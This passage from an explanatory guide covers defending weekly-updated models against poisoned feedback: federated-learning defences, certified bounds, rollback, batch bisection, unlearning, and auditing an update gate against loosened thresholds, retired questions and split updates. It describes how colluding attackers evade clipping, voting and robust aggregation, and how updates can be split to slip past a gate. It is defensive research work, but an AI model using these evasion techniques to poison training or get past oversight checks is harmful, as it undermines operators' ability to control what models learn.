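Here u is the device's change to the weights and ‖u‖ is its length. With n devices, f colluders can then move the average by at most fM / n in one round. To move it by a tenth of M, an attacker needs 100 of the 1,000 devices, or ten devices in each of ten rounds if the other devices don't undo the change. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes a backdoor attack that keeps its updates within the limit from the start. Clipping can also slow learning for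 honest people whose language or vocabulary differs from the majority's, because the model may need a larger change to serve them.

Other methods replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. The median takes the middle value of each weight, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum uses the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. According to the survey, the theoretical limits for a server with 100 devices are 49 malicious devices with the median, 48 with Krum, and 24 with Bulyan, which combines Krum with a form of trimming.

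These limits mostly assume that all devices hold similar data. When the data differ, the limits can prevent an honest minority from affecting the model. For example, if 30 of 100 devices submit updates that raise a weight and the other 70 submit no change to it, taking the median leaves the weight unchanged.

### Dropping the most harmful contributions

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that the theoretical limits protect models less than they seem to. By controlling 20 of 100 devices, they raised Krum's error rate on handwritten digits from 14% to 72%. The theory describes how errors shrink as the data grows, but omits constant factors that can be large in practice.

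As a defence, the team adapted Reject On Negative Impact, the method Nelson and colleagues had used on spam, to whole devices. In each round, the server does the following:

1. For each device, combine all the updates into model A, and all except that device's into model B.
2. Test both models on a small validation set. The device's impact is A's error rate minus B's. A second version of the method uses loss, which also reflects how confident the model was in each answer.
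3. Drop the c updates with the largest impact, where c is the most malicious devices the operator expects, and combine the rest.

Fang and colleagues used 100 validation examples. The table gives error rates when the attackers knew only what was on their own devices. The last column shows the result of dropping every update that either version rejected.

| Combining rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Rejection by error | Rejection by loss | Both |
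|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 12% | 15% | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |

Rejection by loss removed all the damage in the first two cases. It probably did better than rejection by error because one device among 100 rarely changes an answer on a 100-item test, while loss also reflects smaller changes. In the third case, both versions made the model worse, which can happen when the server drops honest updates. Against the attack on Krum, even combining the two versions left the error rate more than three times as high as without an attack.

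Leaving out one contribution at a time works poorly against colluding attackers, who often send nearly identical updates. If the server leaves one out, Krum can select another, so each attacker appears to have had little effect. The invented company would have the same problem if it tested its 20 suspicious accounts individually, because removing any one of them leaves 95 of the 100 false corrections in the batch. It should instead group all the corrections that make the same claim and test them together.

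The method also drops c updates when nobody is attacking. With c set to 20, a fifth of honest devices lose their influence each round. This didn't raise the average error in the experiments without an attack, but an average can't show whether the method keeps dropping updates from the same unusual users. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their defences slow a model's adaptation to new data, since updates based on such data may look malicious.

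### BaFFLe

Users collectively hold far more varied data than an operator can put in a validation set. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, therefore let users' devices test each new model. The system judges only the combined model, so it works even when encryption hides individual updates from the server. One round runs as follows:

1. The server combines the updates into a new global model.
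2. It picks ten devices at random and sends them the new model and the most recently accepted ones, typically 21.
3. Each device runs all the models on its own private, labelled data. For every class, such as "car" or "bird", it calculates how often the model mislabels items in that class and how often it wrongly puts other items there.
4. The device calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. It then uses the local outlier factor, a measure of how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours, to judge whether the latest change is unusual.
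5. If the latest change is more isolated than recent accepted changes were on average, the device votes to reject the model.
6. If the number of votes to reject reaches a quorum, the server discards the new model and keeps the previous one.

With a quorum of five and a history of 20 changes, the devices caught every poisoned model in two image-recognition tasks. They wrongly rejected no clean models on one task and 2% to 3% on the other, compared with 11% to 19% on that same task when the server judged the models alone. When attackers knew the method and tried to evade it, the devices missed 11% of attacks in one of three settings and none in the other two.

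These detection rates come from few attacks. Each setting had five runs with at most three poisoned models per run, and catching 15 out of 15 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 18%. Detection also depended heavily on the length of the history. With ten past changes instead of 20, the system missed every attack on the second task. With 30 past changes, the devices missed between 20% and 60% of attacks on the first task.

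BaFFLe assumes that most of the devices in each round are honest, but a majority is not enough because honest devices can miss an attack that their own data doesn't reveal. In the hardest cases, only about half of them detected it. Andreina and colleagues therefore estimate that the system can tolerate about three malicious voters in ten. Tolerating that many would still require a quorum below five, since only three or four of the seven honest voters would vote to reject.

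Random selection makes it harder to control a vote, but an attacker can wait for a round that happens to select enough malicious devices. If 20% of all devices are malicious, four or more of the ten voters will be malicious in about one round in eight. The chance of this happening at least once in 20 rounds is about 92%. Colluders can also vote against clean models to stop useful updates.

Voting also disadvantages minorities. If an attack affects only a rare kind of input, the people who have such data may notice it but be too few to reach the quorum. An honest update that greatly improves the model for a small group could also look unusual.

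### Newer tests of these defences

Researchers now use BaFFLe and rejection by loss mainly as baselines for newer methods. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) retested BaFFLe on three image and two text datasets. With four malicious devices out of ten, backdoors succeeded more than 45% of the time on average. Four is more than Andreina and colleagues thought the system could tolerate, so this result supports their estimate and does little to contradict their results. BaFFLe detected attacks better on text, where the backdoor disturbed ordinary answers more, and had little to detect when attackers preserved accuracy on the validation data.

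The 2025 paper proposes running the same inputs through each device's model and recording how differently it treats each pair of inputs. The server drops the models whose patterns stand out, then repeats the comparison on the rest. Backdoors succeeded less than 5% of the time with this method, even when 40% of devices were malicious. But the server must have access to each device's model separately, and the method still assumes that most devices are honest.

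*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) also relies on testing by users, but has them examine each contributor's model, including its internal signals, inside protected hardware. The paper reports perfect detection without false alarms in many settings, again assuming that fewer than half the devices are malicious.

Results this good should be read with caution. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are naturally hard to poison, and about 40% used simple attacks. Fang and colleagues also tested their defences on MNIST, so Krum's failures are more informative than the trimmed mean's successes.

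Many filters also exclude honest users. In one set of tests in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), a widely used filter called FLAME flagged 15% to 27% of honest devices as malicious, depending on the dataset, and missed 6% to 14% of the malicious ones.

The most useful recent finding for the invented company is that, of the defences tested against one attack, FLTrust, which uses trusted data, best preserved accuracy. Mouri and colleagues tested their uncoordinated attack on handwritten digits with 20% of devices compromised. Without an attack, accuracy was about 95%. The attack lowered it by 79 to 81 points under four defences, including FLAME, by 12 to 15 points under the median, the trimmed mean and a version of Krum, and by 7 points under FLTrust.

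FLTrust has the server train on a small clean dataset of its own. It then gives each device's update the weight

max(0, cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the device's update and the server's. An update pointing the opposite way gets no weight, and the server rescales the others to the length of its own. This defence doesn't depend on an honest majority. Mouri and colleagues object that a federated server is not supposed to hold clients' data, but the invented company already has answers that its staff have checked. It would have to include small groups' questions among them, or honest updates from those groups could receive little weight.

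An attack that needs 20% of devices is difficult on a large service, because it would take 200,000 devices if there were a million participants. Targeted poisoning depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, so a defence that withstands 20% malicious devices may still fail to stop 20 accounts that submit false corrections about headphones.

### Certified bounds for online poisoning

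A certified bound is a proven limit on the harm that any attacker can do under stated conditions. Most earlier certified bounds assumed that the attacker poisons a dataset once, before training. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) instead consider an attacker who watches the model change and chooses each poisoned example accordingly, as someone could with a model that updates every week.

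The simplest case is a running average. Suppose a share ε of the incoming numbers is poisoned, and each poisoned number can be at most r from the true average. Whatever the attacker's strategy, the long-run expected estimate can be off by at most εr. If 5% of the numbers are poisoned and r = 1, the limit is 0.05.

For other learning methods, Bose and colleagues prove that

long-run average harm ≤ max [ ℓ(θ) + E(λ(θ′)) − λ(θ) ]

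Here θ is the current set of weights, θ′ is the set after the next training step, ℓ(θ) is the harm at θ, such as the loss on questions the operator wants to protect, and E is the expected value. The maximum covers every possible θ and every example the attacker may submit. λ can be any function that assigns a number to a set of weights. If that number stays within fixed limits, its average change per step approaches zero over time, which leaves only the harm. A computer can therefore search for the λ that gives the lowest bound.

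The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Each new example has the same fixed chance ε of being poisoned, and the operator has to know or assume ε.
- Every poisoned example lies within a known range.
- The honest data keeps the same distribution.
- The bound applies to the average over an unlimited time, so the harm in a single week can be greater.
- The team worked out computable bounds only for estimating averages and for linear models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features.

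One experiment used HelpSteer, a public dataset of people's ratings of language-model replies. The researchers used BERT, an older language model, to turn each prompt and reply into a short list of numbers, then trained linear reward models on these lists, one example at a time, to predict helpfulness and correctness ratings. They tried different learning rates and penalties on large weights. Poorly chosen settings had high certified bounds and were vulnerable to simulated attacks, while settings with lower bounds were more robust. An operator could therefore use the bound to choose safer training settings before an attack.

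The invented company could apply this to a simple reward model, but not to the language model that writes its replies. Limiting errors in the reward model doesn't limit what the assistant learns from those rewards. The bound also holds only if the share of false corrections is no higher than the assumed ε. Twenty accounts that submit five false corrections each would supply 5% of a weekly batch of 2,000, the highest share the researchers tested in their image experiments. If the attacker opens 20 more such accounts, the share doubles and a bound calculated for 5% no longer applies.

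## What to do once updates are blocked

Even with limits on each account, some weeks' corrections will produce a candidate that fails the gate. The operator then has six steps to take:

1. Keep the incumbent in service, or restore an earlier version if the incumbent is faulty too.
2. Choose what to freeze: one batch, one source, one topic or everything.
3. Confirm the loss on questions that played no part in the block.
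4. Find the corrections, or the fault in training, that caused it.
5. Remove the cause, train a new candidate and put it through the whole gate.
6. Reopen the frozen channel when it meets a stricter standard than the one for staying open.

### Keeping or restoring a version

Blocking an update leaves the current model running, which is safe only if that model still passes the tests. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that check permissions. In 14 cases that started from a faulty program, every proposed repair failed the tests, so keeping the current program left an unsafe one running. Reverting to the original program, which was correct, restored safety in all 14 cases.

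Old test results are not enough to justify restoring an earlier version. In another experiment, the permission rules changed partway through. Choosing programs by their stored scores kept unsafe ones in 22 of 48 runs, although a correct program was available each time. Retesting the stored programs under the new rules led to a correct choice in all 48 runs, but six of those choices proved unsafe on separate tests that combined events in new ways. If the invented company has shortened its refund period since last month, it should run today's tests on last month's version before restoring it. If no version passes on refunds, staff should answer refund questions until one does.

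The company has to restore more than the weights. Luo and colleagues recommend going back to a compatible set of components, because an old model may not work with newer memory or software. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists what such a set may need, including the earlier configuration, memory format, tool versions, feature switches and steps for converting data back. Restoring the support assistant's old weights achieves little if a false note about refunds stays in shared memory.

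Deleting a bad note may not remove its error from memory, because systems often summarise their notes and the summaries can keep the error. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which deleting only the original entries left leakage scores of 0.20 and 0.22 on two models. Deleting the summaries as well brought both scores to zero. Repairs can also remove good memories. In *MemSecBench* (2026), they removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven recovery procedures. The best one, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64, while searching the text for suspicious content scored 0.036. Operators can delete entries by source only if they recorded each entry's source from the start.

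Rollback doesn't undo harm to users. If a fifth of the invented assistant's 20,000 weekly questions concern refunds, and a version 6 points worse on refunds serves customers for five days, they receive about 170 extra wrong answers. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, but users had already read the advice. The company needs a log of which version wrote each answer so that it can contact the affected customers. It should also keep ratings from those five days out of training, since customers may have rewarded false refund promises.

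Rolling back an assistant that takes actions can cause new harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat a payment or revive a withdrawn permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any rollback mechanism. The company should store its record of completed refunds separately and exclude it from the rollback.

### How much to freeze

| Scope | When it fits | Main cost |
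|---|---|---|
| One batch | A first failure with no known cause | Good corrections wait for a later batch |
| One source | Failures trace back to certain accounts or one data feed | Honest users of that source lose their influence |
| One topic | Failures share a subject, whoever sent the corrections | Wrong answers on that topic last longer |
| Everything | Unrelated topics fail together, or the fault is in the rewards, the training code or the gate | All learning stops |

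The company can check whether a freeze is wide enough by training a candidate without the frozen corrections. If that candidate passes the gate, the rest of the week's work can go ahead. If it fails, the freeze has missed at least part of the cause.

Before looking for a cause, the company should repeat the comparison on new questions. It noticed refunds because they had the worst result of four slices, and the worst of several noisy results usually looks worse than it really is. A non-inferiority gate also blocks candidates when the evidence is inconclusive. Lonkar recommends logging these results separately from proven losses. An inconclusive result is a poor reason to freeze updates, and the company should instead test more questions under a sampling plan fixed in advance.

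### Splitting the batch

To find the cause, the company can divide the corrections into groups, train on half of the groups and see whether the fault appears. If only one group is responsible, the result shows which half contains it, and the company can repeat the test on that half. Finding one faulty group among 64 this way takes six training runs, while testing each group separately could take 64.

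This reasoning fails when two groups do damage only in combination. A random split puts them in different halves 51% of the time, and if they stay together at first, a later split will separate them. Once they are separated, neither half causes the damage. A company that trains on only one half each time will conclude that the harmful group is in the other, and will end up blaming a harmless group.

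The company can detect this problem by training on each half separately. If neither half shows the fault, the company can keep one half in the batch and search the other by repeatedly splitting it, which finds one of the two groups in five rounds. It then keeps that group in the batch and searches the half it had kept whole, which takes another five. Finding a pair that the first split separates therefore takes 11 rounds instead of six, and larger combinations take longer. Finally, the company should confirm that training on the full batch without the suspected groups causes no fault, and that adding them back makes the fault return.

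Each round also needs a clear result, because if each is right 95% of the time, all six will be right only 74% of the time. Grouping corrections by claim helps by keeping all the copies of a false claim together. The company should also read the answers that changed and write questions about what they have in common, so that a narrow fault is easy to see.

### Influence estimates

Influence functions estimate what would happen if the operator removed a training example, without retraining the model. The usual method scores a group by adding up its members' scores, so it misses what examples do in combination. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term:

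change in f ≈ (1/N) · gᵀu + (1/2N²) · uᵀHu

Here f is the error being measured, such as the error on refund questions, and N is the number of training examples. Removing the group changes the weights by an estimated u/N. The gradient g describes how f responds to a small change in the weights, and H describes how that response changes as the weights move. The second term includes a product for every pair of examples in the group. In six tests on small models, the longer formula matched actual retraining much better than the first term alone.

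The evidence for language models is less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effect of changing the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were tracing. However, *Delta-Influence* (2024) traced several poisoning attacks from as little as one affected test example, and retraining without the examples it identified removed the attacks' effects. An operator can reasonably use influence scores to decide which groups to test first, but should retrain before blaming anyone.

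Tracing also depends on records. The method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) requires the server to store intermediate models and users' updates during training. Tracing is easier when the model looks up corrections in a searchable store. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports identifying poisoned texts in such a system with more than 97% accuracy.

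### Removing the cause

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained model with less compute than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods, giving them every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training compute. None of the methods consistently removed the effects of the poisoned data as well as retraining did.

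The results depended on the attack. In one image task, indiscriminate poisoning lowered accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on the clean examples raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. The same method usually failed against targeted poisoning. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the bad examples, cut accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. They tested small models, including the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, so the failure rates may differ for a current assistant.

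Those experiments also assumed that the operator had found all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that, with 1% of the training data manipulated, removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining was not enough to undo the harm. One unlearning method removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the poison, but it lowered overall accuracy and failed completely against another kind of manipulation. A repaired candidate therefore has to pass the topic tests again, whichever repair method the operator used.

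For a weekly system, retraining is usually the better choice. The invented company still has the incumbent and the week's corrections, so it can remove a group with one more weekly training run. Unlearning becomes attractive when poison has been in the model for months. Even then, the company could train from the anchor on all the corrections it still trusts. Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage in starting from a sound version when language models repaired 42 faulty programs. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty code, compared with one when they edited the original. This evidence is only indirect, because rewriting code differs from training weights.

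### Attacks meant to trigger the block

Blocking a model's updates is easier than poisoning it, because the attacker only has to submit updates that fail the test. Suppose a company's assistant still promises a 30-day refund period after the company has cut it to 14 days. A customer who profits from the old answer could flood the company with absurd corrections about refunds, so that it rejects the whole batch, including the honest corrections. If the company tested one batch a week and froze all updates after three failures in a row, the customer could stop all learning in three weeks.

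An automated defence that learns from attacks can also be led to refuse legitimate requests, as Noor and Jiang (2026) found in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. Attackers can target the clean-up too. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned data designed to make removal methods that use little compute inaccurate, which forces the operator to retrain more often.

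Freezing updates on one topic lets the model keep learning about others, but the attacker targeted refunds, so freezing refund corrections gives them what they wanted. Freezing updates from the attacker's accounts avoids this when staff can identify those accounts, though the attacker may open new ones.

Quarantine means holding suspicious groups of updates out of training while the rest of the batch goes ahead. A false alarm then delays honest corrections but doesn't lose them. The weakness of quarantine is that review takes staff time, which an attacker can waste by filling the queue with rubbish. The company should review groups in order of how many customers the disputed answer affects, and set a deadline for deciding on each group.

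The best response to an attack on one topic is to train on trusted corrections separately. The company first trains on corrections that staff have verified and tests that candidate at the gate. It then adds the public corrections and tests again. If the second candidate fails, the company can still deploy the first, so customers get the new refund period however many bad public corrections arrive. This takes about twice as many tests, which use up the error budget faster. The candidate trained on verified corrections needs to pass the same gate because staff make mistakes and attackers can take over their accounts.

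### Reopening

A stricter standard for reopening frozen topics mostly prevents two problems that would arise if passing the ordinary test once were enough. A bad source could resume updating a topic by waiting for a week in which it passed by chance. A topic whose true loss was near the limit would also open and close repeatedly, and customers would receive a different answer each time.

The invented company's topic test triggers an investigation when an update causes five new errors on 40 questions. To reopen a frozen topic, the company could keep the threshold at five but double the number of questions to 80. Each week it would train a trial candidate that includes new corrections on the topic and test it on 80 fresh questions, without releasing it. The topic would reopen after two consecutive trials with fewer than five new errors.

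| Share of answers made wrong | Passes the ordinary test | Passes one trial | Passes two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, an ordinary update | 99% | 91% | 82% |
| 10% | 63% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With at most four weekly trials, a healthy topic would reopen about 98% of the time. A topic where corrections still made 10% of answers wrong would reopen about 2% of the time. If a single pass on the ordinary test were enough to reopen a topic, the second topic would also reopen about 98% of the time within four weeks.

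Updates should resume only when the trials have succeeded, staff can name the cause of the block, and a candidate trained without that cause has passed the whole gate. Failed trials also count as tests, and in Lonkar's scheme the error budget never restarts after a rejection or a rollback. Staff can limit the first release after a freeze to a small share of conversations and write down beforehand what would make them stop it. If four trials fail, or nobody can find the cause, the topic stays open only to staff-verified corrections until a new review.

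### One block in the invented example

Suppose the candidate from the scorecard, whose score on refunds fell from 90% to 84%, is the third in a row to fail on refunds. The figures below are invented.

On Monday the company runs the current tests on the incumbent model, which passes and stays in service. It freezes public corrections about refunds but still accepts them from staff. A candidate trained on the rest of the batch passes the gate, so customers get that week's improvements to answers about deliveries.

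On Tuesday, staff compare the blocked candidate with the incumbent on 400 new refund questions. The incumbent gets 360 right and the candidate gets 341, which confirms the loss. Of the 28 questions that the incumbent got right and the candidate got wrong, 21 involve customers who say their parcel came late. Staff write 40 more questions about late parcels, and the incumbent gets 37 right while the candidate gets 12.

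On Wednesday the engineers split the original batch into two sets of 32 groups. Neither set produces the fault alone, so the engineers search for a pair of groups that produces it together, which takes 12 training runs over 11 rounds. One group contains 45 corrections telling the assistant to believe customers who report a late delivery. The other contains 30 corrections explaining that the refund period starts when the parcel arrives. Both groups match company policy, but together they train the assistant to extend the refund period for anyone who claims a delay, without checking the courier's record.

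Deleting either group would fix the fault but lose good corrections. Instead, staff write 60 examples in which the assistant checks the record first, and add them to the batch. The new candidate gets 38 of the 40 late-parcel questions right, passes the whole gate and is deployed through the staff lane.

Public corrections about refunds stay frozen while the company runs its weekly trials. The first trial produces three new errors in 80. The second produces six, a rate that would pass the ordinary test as three errors in 40. Staff trace the six errors to nine false corrections about gift cards and remove those corrections. The next two trials produce two errors and four, and the company reopens the topic for 5% of refund conversations, then for all of them a week later.

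## Auditing the gate

The people who run a gate usually want updates to go out, which gives them a reason to read a close result generously. An audit brings in someone without that reason, either from another part of the company or from outside. The auditor has to answer three questions:

- Did the company fix its rule before it saw the results?
- Did it follow the rule?
- Does the rule stop bad updates?

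Good records can show whether the company set its rule in advance and followed it. But a company can follow a useless rule perfectly, so finding out whether the rule works takes experiments.

### Fixing the rule in advance

The rule has to be a written file that specifies more than a threshold. For the invented company, it would list the test sets, the slices, the tolerance on each slice, the confidence level, the anchor, the cumulative cap, the conditions for repeating a test and the people who may override a verdict. If the file omits any of these, the company can decide it after seeing the results.

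To prove that the file came first, the company computes its hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from the file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash. The company gives the hash to the auditor before the first test, and the auditor later checks that the file still produces it.

The rule will sometimes have to change, for instance when the company starts selling in a new country and needs a new slice. Each new version should have its own hash, date and stated reason, and should apply only to batches the company has not yet tested.

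### The decision log

Each run of the gate needs an entry in a log, whatever the verdict.

| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the incumbent and the candidate | Whether the models in the test are the ones that served customers |
| Hash of the batch, and the source of each correction | Whether anyone added or removed corrections after the test, and which updates share sources |
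| Version of each test set, with any questions retired since the last run | Whether both models answered the same valid questions |
| Scores on every slice, with counts of answers newly right and newly wrong | Whether the arithmetic supports the verdict |
| Version of the rule and the threshold in force | Whether the rule is older than the result |
| Verdict, time and the person responsible | Whether the release came after the pass |
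| Any override, with its reason and approver | How often people set the gate aside |

The counts of changed answers are easy to leave out, but nobody can recompute the verdict without them, because the two accuracy scores alone aren't enough to calculate the standard error.

*Development-time threats*, a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, recommends storing checksums (hashes used to detect tampering) of approved weights and checking the weights against them before deployment and at every update. It also recommends keeping feedback data and reward functions under version control, and having different people write, review and deploy changes. In the invented company, the engineer who prepares a candidate should therefore not be able to edit its log entry.

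The company can make later edits visible by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match. The auditor has to hold a copy of the latest hash, since otherwise the company could rebuild the whole chain.

A chain of hashes cannot reveal a test that the company never logged, but the auditor can look for one by comparing the log with the computing records. If the records show 60 full training runs in a year and the log contains 52 candidates, the company has eight runs to explain. They may be abandoned experiments or candidates that the company left out of the log after they failed.

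### Loosened thresholds and split updates

Suppose a candidate scores 0.7 points below the incumbent. With a 1-point tolerance, the gate accepts measured drops of up to 0.36 points, so it blocks the candidate. If the company widens the tolerance to 1.5 points the following week, the gate accepts drops of up to 0.86 points, and the same candidate passes.

The auditor can find such cases by recomputing every verdict under each earlier version of the rule and listing the updates that passed only because the rule had changed. One case may have a good explanation, but if most rule changes come within days of a blocked batch and let that batch through, the company is adjusting its rule to fit its results.

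A company can also make the gate easier to pass by retiring test questions, without changing the tolerance. The candidate that fell by 0.7 points had a net loss of 28 correct answers out of 4,000. If it changed 6% of answers in total, retiring 13 of the questions it newly got wrong would let it pass. An auditor should look closely at questions the company declared outdated soon after a failure, and check whether company policy really changed.

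Repeating the test also loosens it. A candidate that truly loses 1 point has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests on new questions. A server crash is a good reason to repeat a test, but the log should record the reason before the new result arrives.

The tolerance applies to each release separately, so someone can get around it by splitting an update. Suppose a batch would lower accuracy by 1.5 points and change 6% of answers. As a single update, it has less than a 0.2% chance of passing. If someone splits it into three updates that each lower accuracy by half a point and change 2% of answers, each has about a 72% chance of passing, because the test is more precise when fewer answers change. All three would pass at the first attempt about 38% of the time.

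To detect this, the auditor looks for releases close together whose corrections share sources or claims, then compares the version before the first release with the version after the last as if they were one update. The company can remove the advantage of splitting if its rule counts everything released in one week as one update. Splitting can also evade the topic tests, which cover only claims with at least ten corrections, because someone could limit each batch to nine corrections per claim. The auditor should group corrections by claim across the whole year to prevent this.

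Overriding a block is legitimate when waiting would do more harm than the update, such as when the deployed model is revealing customers' addresses. The auditor should check that the reason for each override predates the release, and should retest the updates released this way. If the company overrode six of its eight blocks, the gate was advisory in practice.

### Seeded trials

In a seeded trial, the auditor puts updates of known quality through the gate without telling its operators which ones they are. The company could run one as follows:

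1. Someone outside the gate team prepares bad updates by adding harmful corrections to copies of real batches, and good updates from corrections that staff have verified.
2. That person tests each resulting candidate on a large separate set of questions, to confirm that the bad ones exceed the tolerance and the good ones do no harm.
3. The candidates enter the gate in random order, mixed with the real ones and labelled in the same way.
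4. The operators run the whole procedure, including the topic tests and the reading of changed answers, and log a verdict.
5. A lock that the auditor controls stops any seeded candidate from reaching customers.
6. The auditor reveals which candidates were seeded only after all the verdicts are in.

The audit needs to include good updates because a gate that blocks everything would catch every bad one. Operators who knew that every seeded update was bad could also catch them all by blocking everything. If the gate blocks 7 of 40 good updates, its estimated false-block rate is 17.5%, close to the 17% calculated for a 1-point tolerance.

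Suppose the gate accepts none of 60 bad updates. Its true false-acceptance rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no acceptances in 60 independent trials is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The limit depends heavily on the number of trials, and a single acceptance raises it considerably.

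| Bad updates in the trial | Upper limit if the gate accepts none | Upper limit if it accepts one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The limit applies only to the kinds of harm in the trial, in the proportions the auditor used. If the 60 updates cover six kinds of harm with ten examples each, the limit for any one kind is 26%. The trial gives no limit for attacks the auditor didn't think of.

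The auditor should seed losses of several sizes and report the results for each size separately, because the severity of a loss matters as much as its kind. SIFT's gate blocked a candidate whose score on business articles had fallen by 26 points, but testing 60 updates that bad would give the invented company almost no information about how its gate handles losses of 2 points on refunds. Updates that lose exactly the tolerance should pass about 5% of the time, so three acceptances among 60 such updates would mean that the gate is working as designed.

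Training is the most demanding part of the audit. Testing 60 bad updates and 40 good ones takes 100 training runs, or nearly two years at the company's pace of one run a week. Two seeded runs a week would finish the trial in about a year, but if the company changed the gate's rule halfway through, the earlier results would not apply to the new rule. A smaller model would need less compute for each run, but the results would then apply to that model rather than the deployed one.

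### Replaying past decisions

A replay tests the gate on updates that users sent, rather than on the invented harms used in seeded trials. The auditor takes the pairs of incumbents and candidates from the log, runs them on the company's sealed test set, and compares the new verdicts with the old ones.

This requires the company to keep every candidate, including the blocked ones. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, so a year of weekly candidates needs about 7 terabytes. Storing them costs little compared with training. Cursor produces a new checkpoint about every five hours, so it would have up to 1,750 candidates a year and might keep only a random sample.

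The sealed questions also need dates. If the invented company cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 days in June, a replay of a March decision has to count 30 days as the right answer.

The replay has sampling error too, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the original was a mistake. If all 40 updates the company accepted in a year were harmless, about seven would still fail a replay on 4,000 new questions by chance, but twenty failures would be a serious warning. The auditor should judge the total and examine individual updates only when they fail by a wide margin. Replaying the blocked candidates gives a similar estimate of how many good updates the company lost.

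The company may also want to know what a stricter tolerance would have done. A replay can show this for only one decision at a time, because each decision affects which models come later. For example, if the stricter gate had blocked the update in week 10, the incumbent in week 11 and every later candidate would have been different.

To protect the sealed set, the auditor should report only totals to the engineers.

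### The FDA's change control plans

The most detailed official guidance on updating models after release covers medical devices, so it doesn't apply to a shop's support assistant. A US law from December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future updates and the tests they must pass. Updates that follow the plan need no new application.

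The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for devices that use AI, including those that update themselves automatically. The current edition, finalized in August 2025, keeps the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that this edition sets out which changes still need a new application.

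Much of the 2024 text would suit any gate:

- The manufacturer fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails them, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update.
- Tests compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. These correspond to the anchor and the incumbent, and the double comparison guards against the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues had described in 2019.
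- Changing the plan generally requires a new application, so a manufacturer cannot quietly loosen a threshold after a failure.
- Manufacturers should consider how to stop developers from learning too much about reused test data, how to prevent malicious additions to the data, and when to return to an earlier version.

As an exception, a manufacturer may test again after a failure if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable when a test machine breaks, but a manufacturer eager to release an update could apply the exception too broadly, so an auditor should read the explanation for every repeated test.

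The guidance is nonbinding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device can become illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

The FDA's guidance doesn't set a maximum loss of performance. In one of its examples, a manufacturer wants its hospital monitor to give fewer false alarms. The updated monitor's sensitivity has to stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original's, but the FDA gives that margin only as a placeholder, "z%". The FDA adds in a footnote that a real plan should include specific criteria whenever possible, so it expects a number but leaves the manufacturer to propose and justify it.

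Regulators in other countries are taking a similar approach. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Under it, a plan should include criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful", and a mechanism that keeps failed changes out of use. The document imposes no requirements of its own and leaves the criteria to each manufacturer's plan.

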